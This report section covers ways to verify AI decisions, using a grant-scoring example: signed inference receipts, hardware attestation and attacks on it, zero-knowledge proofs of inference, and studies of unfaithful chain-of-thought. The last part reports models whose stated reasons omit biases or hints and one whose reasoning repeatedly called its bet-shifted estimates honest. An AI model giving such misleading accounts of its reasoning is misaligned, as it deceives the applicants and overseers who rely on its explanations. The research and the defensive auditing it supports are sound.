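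### Receipts for individual answers

If every organisation invents its own format for signed records, an auditor needs a different program for each one. Two formats from 2026 are meant to prevent this. Both build on *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, the IETF's general format for signed claims about devices and software.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a format for a receipt, a signed record that ties one output to the model, input and environment. Tsyrulnikov submitted it to the IETF as a draft, which the IETF treats as work in progress, not a standard. His company, Cyntrisec, works on this technology, and he has applied for a US patent that may cover parts of the format. He offers everyone a royalty-free licence, according to *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR related to draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt* (2026). Several other drafts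 compete with AIR, including the IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026).

The software that runs the model signs each AIR receipt with a key that it created inside the TEE. The processor's attestation has to include the matching public key, or the receipt shows only that somebody with some key signed it. A receipt has 16 compulsory fields, and a verifier can confirm five of them:

| Fields | How a verifier can check them |
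|---|---|
| Hashes of the model, the request and the response | Compare them with files or reference values he already has |
| Hash of the processor's attestation, and the measurements | Obtain the attestation, verify it and compare |
| Issuer, time, receipt number, format, model name, model version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | No outside evidence; he has only the software's own statement |

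For example, a receipt's security mode can be "production" or "evaluation". A verifier should reject a receipt marked "evaluation" but shouldn't take "production" as evidence of anything, because dishonest software could write it too.

Correct hashes of the flood-sensor application and the 61 don't by themselves prove that the model produced the 61 from that application. The auditor also has to read the attested software and confirm that it signs real results. The hash of the model identifies the files, but the software may round the weights further after loading them. The receipt has no fields for the temperature or seed, so the auditor couldn't use it alone to repeat the run.

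The timing of the decision is also uncertain. The attestation usually dates from when the software started, which might be weeks before it scored the application. A nonce proves that a receipt is fresh only to the person who chose the nonce, so it doesn't help an auditor who arrives six months later. The time in the receipt comes from the software's own clock. The funder should therefore get an outside timestamp for each receipt as soon as it is issued.

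Missing receipts are hard to detect. The sequence number should increase by one with each receipt, but it resets whenever the software restarts. An official could restart the software, score an application several times and discard the unwanted receipts. Tsyrulnikov leaves this problem to outside measures, such as a public log that must include every receipt.

AIR also covers only the CPU. A funder that uses an H100 can issue AIR receipts, but the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. The auditor has to obtain the GPU's attestation separately.

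The other format, TRACE, is mainly for AI agents that handle sensitive data. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that it would take over the specification from OPAQUE.

All of them have a reason to promote attestation. OPAQUE is a confidential computing vendor, according to Infosecurity Magazine. AMD and Intel make the chips, and Microsoft rents out machines that use them. The foundation and OPAQUE together run the conference where TRACE first appeared, according to the Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026 Schedule Showcases Next Era of AI Sovereignty* (2026). The companies' praise for the format is therefore weak evidence that it is useful, though their interest in it doesn't make it bad.

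The first public version of TRACE includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the model's name and version, and a hash of its weights
- the type of processor and the measurement
- a hash of the rules the agent had to follow, and whether the system enforced them
- how confidential the data was
- a hash of the agent's tool calls, and their number
- details of how the developer built the software
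- the verdict of an outside verifier
- a link to an entry in a public log
- a public key for checking signatures

An AIR receipt contains only evidence, so the recipient has to judge the processor's attestation or find someone who can. A TRACE record can include that judgment, which is more convenient for a verifier without much expertise but requires trusting whoever made the judgment.

The sample could help a bank show a regulator that its agent followed certain rules, but it contains no hash of the prompt or the final output, so it wouldn't link the flood-sensor application to a score of 61. For an AI judge in a prediction market, the hash of the tool calls might be the most useful part, because people could use it to check which searches the judge made.

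The sample also includes the name of a closed model from Anthropic and a hash of its weights. A customer who rents the model can't calculate this hash, so in practice Anthropic would have to supply it.

Mboizi (2026) lists further limits in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*. A TRACE record doesn't prove that the agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. It doesn't contain the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. It also doesn't protect the TEE from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use.

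### Whom the verifier has to trust

Anyone who can use the chip maker's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for any program, even without owning the chip, as Gloria Z notes. Outsiders can't inspect most of the chip's design or how the maker stores its keys. For Nitro Enclaves, Amazon takes the maker's role and also runs the machines. This protects an applicant from a dishonest funder but not from Amazon, though Amazon has no obvious interest in flood sensors.

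In February 2025, Google found that AMD's chips used an insecure hash to check updates to their lowest-level code, so an attacker could load malicious code beneath a TEE, according to Unmitigated Risk. Once a chipmaker fixes such a flaw, verifiers can reject attestations from machines that still have the old firmware. Attestations from before the discovery are harder to judge, because an auditor can't rule out that someone already knew about the flaw and used it.

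In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server (SecurityWeek) and equipment costing less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such keys, an attacker can also run a model on an Nvidia GPU without protection while claiming that it is protected. Two other attacks on TEEs had come out weeks earlier.

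Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix, according to SC Media. Chipmakers originally designed TEEs to stop attacks by other software, and they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. That is reasonable for a company worried about hackers or a curious administrator, but much less reassuring for an applicant who suspects the funder if the server is on the funder's premises.

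Somebody could also extract an attestation key from a machine at home, without access to the funder's server, and use it to state falsely that the machine is running the funder's approved software. The maker's certificate would still be valid, so the auditor should accept attestations only from particular machines in a data centre he trusts, not from any genuine chip.

An official who can add his own program's hash to the list of approved hashes (the reference values) doesn't need to attack the chip. This is another reason for an independent body to keep the list.

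A funder can reduce its dependence on one hardware maker by running each decision on two kinds of hardware. An attacker would then have to break both TEEs to falsify a result, but breaking either one would be enough to read the rubric. Schnabl and colleagues point out that, in their own system, this improves integrity but weakens secrecy.

These weaknesses matter more when someone could gain more by exploiting them. An official who wants to help a friend get a small grant will probably look for an easier method than extracting keys from a processor. But in a prediction market with $7 million in trades, a device for less than $1,000 is a small expense for a trader who could profit from a false result. Such a market should run its AI judge in a data centre where no trader can reach the machines, and let traders rerun the decision.

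## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced the output

An auditor who accepts an attestation has to trust the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes that need. The funder could score the flood-sensor application on any computer, and the applicant could still confirm on an ordinary laptop that the committed model gives it a score of 61. If the proof is zero-knowledge, she learns nothing about the weights.

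### Turning a model into equations

The procedure is roughly the same in all recent systems:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It rewrites the model so that it uses only whole numbers and follows a fixed rule for every rounding. Each input then has exactly one correct output.
3. It expresses every operation in the model as an equation.
4. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
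5. It proves that these results satisfy all the equations.
6. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output.

Rounding is a simple example of step 3. To show that 100 divided by 8, rounded down, is 12, the provider supplies the remainder, 4, and proves that 100 = 8 × 12 + 4 and that the remainder is between 0 and 7. Without the second condition, the provider could claim that the answer is 11 and the remainder 12. Some functions, such as the exponential function that turns logits into probabilities, have no convenient equation. For these, the provider publishes a table of values in advance and proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table.

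The equations use a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a certain prime. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A dishonest provider could use equations that are true only in clock arithmetic to change the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. To prevent this exploit, Solberg sets limits on all the numbers in the model so that no equation can wrap around.

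Sable's proof involves about 700 billion table lookups for 16,384 tokens of text and a model with 32 billion parameters. The verifier makes a few random checks, each covering a huge number of operations at once, because it can't check the lookups one by one.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and an old method called Freivalds' algorithm can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose matrix A has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 0) and (1, 2). The provider says that their product C has the rows (11, 2) and (19, 8).

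1. The verifier picks two random numbers, here r = (3, 7).
2. She multiplies B by r and gets (5×3 + 0×7, 1×3 + 2×7) = (15, 17).
3. She multiplies A by this result and gets (2×15 + 1×17, 3×15 + 4×17) = (47, 113).
4. She multiplies the provider's C by r and gets (11×3 + 2×7, 19×3 + 8×7) = (47, 113).

The two results match, as they must if C is correct. If the provider had changed the 19 to a 20, step 4 would have given 116 instead of 113.

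A provider that knew r beforehand could cheat by changing the 19 to 26 and the 8 to 5, because 26×3 + 5×7 is also 113. The provider therefore has to commit to C before anyone picks r. If each random number can take two billion values, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns takes about 134 billion multiplications, but checking the product this way takes only 79 million.

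In this simple version, the verifier needs both matrices, and one of them contains the weights. Sable and similar systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck. The verifier mixes the rows of A and the columns of B in random proportions, which reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about one long sum. In each round, the two sides use a new random number to halve the number of terms in the sum. A sum of 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds, after which the verifier needs only one number calculated from the weights.

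The provider uses the commitment to prove that this number is right. In Sable, the commitment covers an expanded copy of the weights that is twice as long as the original. Any change to the weights alters at least about half of the copy, so opening 153 random places is enough to catch a false claim.

The provider calculates the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know them before it commits. The verifier therefore doesn't have to be present to supply them, and anyone can recalculate the same hashes years later. If the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers, forging a Sable proof would take on the order of 2¹⁰³ hash calculations, far more than any computer can do.

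### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. FlashProve produces zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that the verifier can check without contacting the provider.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests. It then generates the proofs after the model has replied. Razzaq reports that FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second on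 one H100 GPU when it handles 24 requests together, so a batch takes just under four minutes. For a single request, the speed falls to 17 tokens per second, and a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about a minute.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a proof size of 18.78 MB. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one, and doesn't require a GPU. Making the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM. The vLLM figure is for processing a prompt, which is faster than generating a reply of the same length.

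By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, showing that it is the model's most probable choice given all the preceding text. If the funder's model writes the score first, the default proof covers the 61 but not the explanation that follows. If the model reasons for a page before giving a score, the proof does not show that the model wrote that page. An official could write a damning page himself, let the model add a low score, and get a valid proof.

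FlashProve can also check every token of a reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to its speed. But in this mode, it accepts tokens that weren't the model's first choice, within limits that the user sets. The verifier must know those limits, and even a valid proof doesn't establish how the text came about. Solberg adds that if someone cuts off the end of a reply, FlashProve accepts the rest as a shorter reply.

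Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other limits that Anthropic acknowledges. The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. The flood-sensor application has 10,000 tokens, so the funder can't use FlashProve for it. FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and someone who measures how long each proof takes might learn something about the weights. Ticong notes that Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

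### What the Lean proofs cover

A mistake in the protocol could let a false proof pass, so the team formally proved the protocol's three main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The properties are completeness (an honest provider's proof passes), soundness (a false proof has practically no chance of passing) and zero knowledge (the proof doesn't reveal the weights).

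FlashProve has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and formally proven to accept only what the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so Anthropic expects people to use the faster C++ verifier, which has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, according to Help Net Security. A court or auditor checking one important decision could wait for the Lean verifier.

The software that produces the proofs has not been formally proven correct either. This matters more to the provider, whose weights a bug could leak, than to the applicant, because if the verifier is sound, a faulty or dishonest prover can't make it accept a false score.

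Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions describe the right thing. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

### Proving a whole reply

Sable, also from November 2026, can prove much more of a decision. A Sable proof covers every token the model generated, the random sampling and the rule for when to stop, so nobody can shorten the reply unnoticed. The sampling seed comes from a hash of the prompt, the commitment to the weights and a random number that the client chose.

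If the applicant supplied that number when she submitted her application, an official couldn't try different seeds. He could still keep refusing to score her, claiming a technical fault and asking for a new number, until he got a seed he liked. Solberg suggests counting these refusals. The funder could also promise in advance to use the first number it receives.

Solberg tested the system on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using a single GPU. The table compares the system with FlashProve and with zkLLM, a 2024 system, using the figures Solberg gives for zkLLM.

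| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text in the tests | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time to make a proof | 803 seconds | About 1 minute, or 4 minutes for 24 requests | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 398 seconds for 16,384 |
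| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The replies in Sable's tests were only 16 tokens long and the rest was prompt, but Solberg says the cost depends almost entirely on the total length. The split would be similar for a funder, whose applications are long and scores are short. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof for 16,384 tokens costs about 28 cents, so the funder could prove all 400 of its scores in 44 hours for about $110.

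The funder could also wait and make proofs only for applicants who appeal. Proofs for twenty appeals would take a little over two hours and cost less than $6. Unlike an attestation, which has to come from the original run, a proof can come later, provided that the funder used the whole-number model for the decision and kept the record.

Proving time is a bigger problem for a company that answers millions of requests a day. Solberg estimates that making a proof takes about 90 times as long as generating the same text with an ordinary fast system. Even if the company proved only a random 1% of its requests, it would need almost twice as much GPU time as before.

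Sable's main weakness is that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a small part of the expanded copy of the weights, and after about 19,000 proofs somebody could reconstruct the whole model, so Sable is suitable only for open models. The proofs are also large, at 141 MB for 4,096 tokens and 362 MB for 16,384. Solberg considers this acceptable for an auditor but too much to send with every reply. The planned solution is a second, shorter proof that a verifier accepted the first, but MoonMath.ai has built only parts of this so far.

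*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving every token of a reply. Most of the team works at Lagrange Labs, a company that develops cryptographic proofs.

### How the cost has fallen

Infobae reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model that Anthropic used. On these figures, FlashProve is about 900 times as fast for a single request and more than 5,000 times as fast for a batch. Comparisons between different models are less exact. Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, but Solberg attributes part of the difference to a newer GPU. The two systems also prove different things.

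Many researchers had considered full proofs impractical for large models. As late as March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) called their computational cost "prohibitive". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting, described them as historically many orders of magnitude slower than the model itself, but said the gap was closing. Since November, anyone with a suitable GPU and enough memory has been able to prove an output from a 400-billion-parameter model in about a minute. The models are still smaller than many commercial ones, and even 16,384 tokens would be too few for an AI judge that reads several long news reports.

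Anchuri and colleagues propose a method for cases where a full proof would take too much computation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of a run in a Merkle tree, then opens only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. This cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. As with rerunning a sample of decisions, the random paths can miss a few falsified results.

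### The proved model is a different model

Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between runs. FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version, which often chooses a different next token. Solberg reports how often the two versions agree on the most probable next token in WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text:

| Model and version | Agreement with the original |
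|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve | 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary 8-bit compression | 95.5% |

These differences add up over a reply. If two versions differ on 6.8% of tokens, independently at each token, they will produce the same 60-token reply only about 1.5% of the time. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point models matched the first choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A provider that honestly served the floating-point model would therefore fail the strict check almost every time.

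On standard tests, the whole-number versions do only slightly worse than the originals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B answered 81.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% of school maths problems, compared with 88.6%. But a model's behaviour can change even when its test scores barely do. On the maths problems, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, while the whole-number version did so 527 times.

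The flood-sensor score would be especially sensitive because the logits for 61 and 64 differ by only 0.34. In Solberg's tests on multiple-choice questions, the whole-number versions changed the gap between the two leading answers by 1.8 to 2.3 on the same scale, although Solberg later improved two of the three. Changes of that size could easily turn the 61 into a 64, or a 64 into a 66.

A funder can avoid the mismatch by using the whole-number model for its decisions from the start. It then has to test that version on old applications rather than rely on tests of the original. It would lose little speed when writing text. Sable's whole-number model wrote 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, slightly more than the ordinary 8-bit version, and ran at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once, but it was considerably slower at reading long prompts.

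More precise arithmetic would bring the two versions closer together but slow down the proof. The largest known source of error in Qwen2.5-32B is in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words are relevant to the current one. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for some of the numbers there would remove about a third of the loss in text prediction, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% to 68% longer.

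### Proving the model that providers normally run

Commercial providers are unlikely to replace their models with whole-number versions just to make proofs possible. *FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, attempts to prove the floating-point model's computation directly. The provider keeps its usual number formats, random sampling and batching. The proof shows that the result of each operation is within a permitted distance of the exact answer, without revealing the provider's system prompt or the model's hidden reasoning.

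In the earlier example of a computer with three significant digits, the two possible sums were 1,000 and 1,010, and the exact answer is 1,008. If the permitted distance from the exact answer is 10, both honest results pass, but so does 999, which neither order produces. A dishonest provider could choose the most useful permitted value at each step, and could do this billions of times in a large model. Yao and colleagues occasionally succeeded with this kind of attack under the looser of their two limits.

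A wide tolerance could also let a provider substitute a calculation that takes less computing power. If the limits allow for the normal rounding errors of 8-bit arithmetic, a provider that promised 16-bit arithmetic might be able to use 8-bit unnoticed.

*FlashProve-Next* reports that, across five models, its checks rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and none of 1.96 million rows of other operations. An honest provider should therefore rarely fail. But a check that accepted everything would also have no false rejections, so these results don't show how much cheating the checks would miss. To judge that, a verifier has to look at the thresholds and at tests with deliberately altered calculations. The system's Lean proofs aren't enough, because a protocol can perfectly enforce a threshold that is too loose.

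### What the verifier needs and trusts

To check a FlashProve proof, the applicant needs the prompt, the output, the proof and 6.5 MB of data for the commitment. Checking a Sable proof takes 19 to 40 seconds on an ordinary processor core, depending on the length of the text. Each proof covers one particular text, so she must compare her application with the version in the prompt.

Sable's check fails unless the verifier has the entire text that the model received, including anything the provider added. This protects customers against hidden prompts, but it also means that the funder can't let applicants check a proof without showing them the rubric. If the rubric is to stay secret, an auditor would have to check the proof for them. *FlashProve-Next* would let the funder hide part of the prompt, but the applicant would then need another reason to believe that the hidden part was the announced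 rubric, such as an earlier commitment to it.

The applicant also has to get the commitment from someone other than the funder or its provider. Otherwise, the funder could commit to a bad model and give her valid proofs of that model's scores. Sable's weights are public, so anyone can recalculate its commitment from them. With a closed model, she has to rely on an independent body that has tested it. The testers could demand a proof for each answer during the test and publish the commitment used in those proofs. Anyone who later receives a valid proof with the same commitment would know that the tested model produced the output.

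Apart from that, she has to trust only the hash function and the program that checks the proof, not a chip maker, a committee or an honest challenger. This is especially useful for a prediction market, where the people best able to rerun a decision may have bet on the result. A market with $7 million in trades could afford 28 cents for a proof, as long as the evidence fits into 16,384 tokens.

Like an attestation, a proof starts from the text that reached the model, so it is still valid if the city's letter is forged. It also doesn't show that the model is fair, and the commitment identifies the weights but not the data or methods that produced them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that similar proofs could cover the training of the largest models.

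Even a proof of every multiplication behind the applicant's score of 61 wouldn't tell her why she lost four points. If the funder is willing to rerun the model with a different university on the cover page, it can prove that run too, and she can compare the two scores.

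## Whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

The flood-sensor applicant's decision record contains two sentences that describe her work plan as thin. A signature, an attestation or a cryptographic proof can show that the model generated those sentences and that nobody edited them, but not that the work plan is why she got a 61.

A language model calculates each token only from the text before it, so an explanation that comes after the score can't have caused the score. After writing "61", the model continues with text that fits a 61. If it had by chance written "66" instead, it might have praised the same work plan.

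The funder can have the model reason first and give the score at the end, so that the reasoning can influence the score. But the model still calculates the score from text that includes the application, with the university's name on the cover page. That name could lower the score directly, or it could make the reasoning about the work plan harsher. In both cases, the reasons the applicant reads would be about the work plan.

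An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for written reasoning, which would mean the following for the 61:

- Each step matters. If someone changes "the work plan is thin" to "the work plan is thorough" and the score stays at 61, that step was irrelevant.
- The score depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning isn't a justification for a score that something else determined.
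- The reasoning includes every important cause.
- The steps follow from one another and meet the relevant standards, such as the rubric.

A model's written reasoning doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model, but researchers often rely on it without checking it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and 21.7% treated the reasoning as a true account of how the model worked. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

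### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran the experiments closest to the applicant's case. They had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and looked for influences that the models' reasoning didn't mention:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as religion or a formal tone.
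2. It then writes two versions of each application that differ only in that factor.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
5. Another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. The factor counts as unmentioned if no more than 30% of these texts give it as a reason.

In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion, and the model's explanations for the two decisions each look reasonable on their own. It gave the ratio of debt to income as its reason for rejecting one applicant, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

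| Task | Model | Change to the application | Effect on acceptances, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Better English | +4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | More formal tone | +4.4 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Knowledge of Spanish, which the job didn't ask for | +4.0 |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | +4.3 |

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the reason. The method caught 34 of 40 hidden biases and didn't wrongly flag any of the 40 stated ones. However, the rewritten applications may still differ in unintended ways, and the models date from 2025. The effects are also small. If a funder with 400 applications had a bias of 3.7 percentage points, changing that factor in all of them would change the number of acceptances by about 15.

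*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in newer models. In one test, the researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's usual median answer, so a model that ignored the bet should have favored the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

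Some models wrote openly that the bet was influencing their estimates. Qwen3.6, for example, wrote that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause. Claude models usually wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described these estimates as honest.

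Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the bet influenced it, but many answers together can show that some of the denials are false. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers help the good cause, when chance would give 50. The simplest explanation is that the bet determined 80 answers and the other 20 split evenly. If so, and only 20 of the 90 explanations mention a possible influence, at least 60 of the remaining 70 are wrong. An auditor can therefore show that a funder's explanations are unreliable without knowing whether the one given to a particular applicant is wrong.

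In another test, which resembles grant scoring, Betley and colleagues gave AI agents four answers to each question and asked for the best one. One model had written all four, but the file labelled them at random as the work of different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. The agents never mentioned the labels in the text they wrote for users. The researchers didn't check the agents' internal reasoning in this test.

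Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. A funder could likewise delete the university's name before the model sees an application, which is safer than trusting the model's explanation.

Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the companies. Some of the tests are also artificial. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted no biases in *Would this change your answer?* and still found that reasoning models have many behaviours whose cause is hard to predict, even from the visible reasoning. Some of these behaviours were examples of unfaithful reasoning.

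### Earlier tests with planted hints

This research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

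In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mention the hints that influence their answers. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

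Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If it switched to the hinted answer, Young had another model check whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
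| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which put the wrong answer in position A, influenced too few answers for a useful comparison.

The 12 models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his standard for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall average to 82.6%. These percentages therefore depend on the test as much as on the models, and a funder shouldn't use them as error rates for its own system.

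The difference between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. The two-sentence explanation given to the applicant is part of the final answer, so an auditor who can read the reasoning may learn much more than the applicant can.

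Betley and colleagues point out that newer models often ignore planted hints, which leaves little to measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to the method itself, arguing that failing to mention a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because nobody should expect a model's internal computation to translate neatly into steps. A model might solve most of a physics problem as described and use the hint, a professor's opinion, only to choose between two close options. Its account would be incomplete but still useful, although for a rejected applicant the missing part could be the one that matters.

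### When the reasoning has to do the work

A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on a difficult problem it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person uses scratch paper. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore asks whether the reasoning contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, rather than whether it contains everything. Its experiments suggest that the reasoning might contain enough.

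One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its actual reasons is to alter its written reasoning and let it continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models reached the right answer on easy questions regardless of the alteration, but followed the altered text on hard questions even when it was wrong. Across almost 29,000 continuations, question difficulty mattered far more than the type of alteration. This test shows when the written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether it describes everything that happens inside the model.

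*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) instead hides the hint inside a problem that the model has to work through before it can use the hint. In tests of 11 models, whether this required written reasoning depended on the model. For example, most needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. Models also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't have to, unless they had been told to conceal it.

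Other experiments show that the steps a model writes down can differ from the ones it actually used. Barez and colleagues describe one in which researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models solved some problems using plainly illogical steps. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed 13 of its own faulty solutions in a separate session, it marked a step as illogical in every one.

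The model's written reasoning is most informative to the funder when the task requires intermediate steps, such as checking whether a two-year schedule leaves enough time to install fifty sensors. A preference for a famous university or polished English requires no such steps, so the model can act on it without writing anything down. Applicants are most likely to worry about these preferences. Stronger models can also do more without writing, so a test on last year's model doesn't show what this year's model can leave out of its written reasoning.

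### Reasoning that the provider summarises or hides

A funder that rents a closed model may never see its original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the company doesn't return it under any setting. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, which Anthropic says it uses to prevent misuse. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they get no readable reasoning unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, also offers summaries on request but not the original text.

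A signed summary proves even less than signed reasoning, because it is one model's description of another model's text. It can also be wrong in ways that make the reasoning look better. Betley and colleagues compared summaries from Claude Opus 4.8 in the giraffe test with the original reasoning, which was three to four times as long. Some summaries connected a change in the estimate to the donation threshold, so the researchers classified them as admitting the influence. They classified none of the originals that way. The originals almost always contained a claim to be unbiased, which the summaries sometimes left out.

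Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers send back in later requests so the model can continue from it. The funder could store this copy in the decision record, but neither the funder nor an auditor could read it without Anthropic's help. OpenAI reports how many tokens the reasoning took. In an example from its guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were hidden reasoning. An auditor can use this count to tell roughly how much text is missing, but not what it contained.

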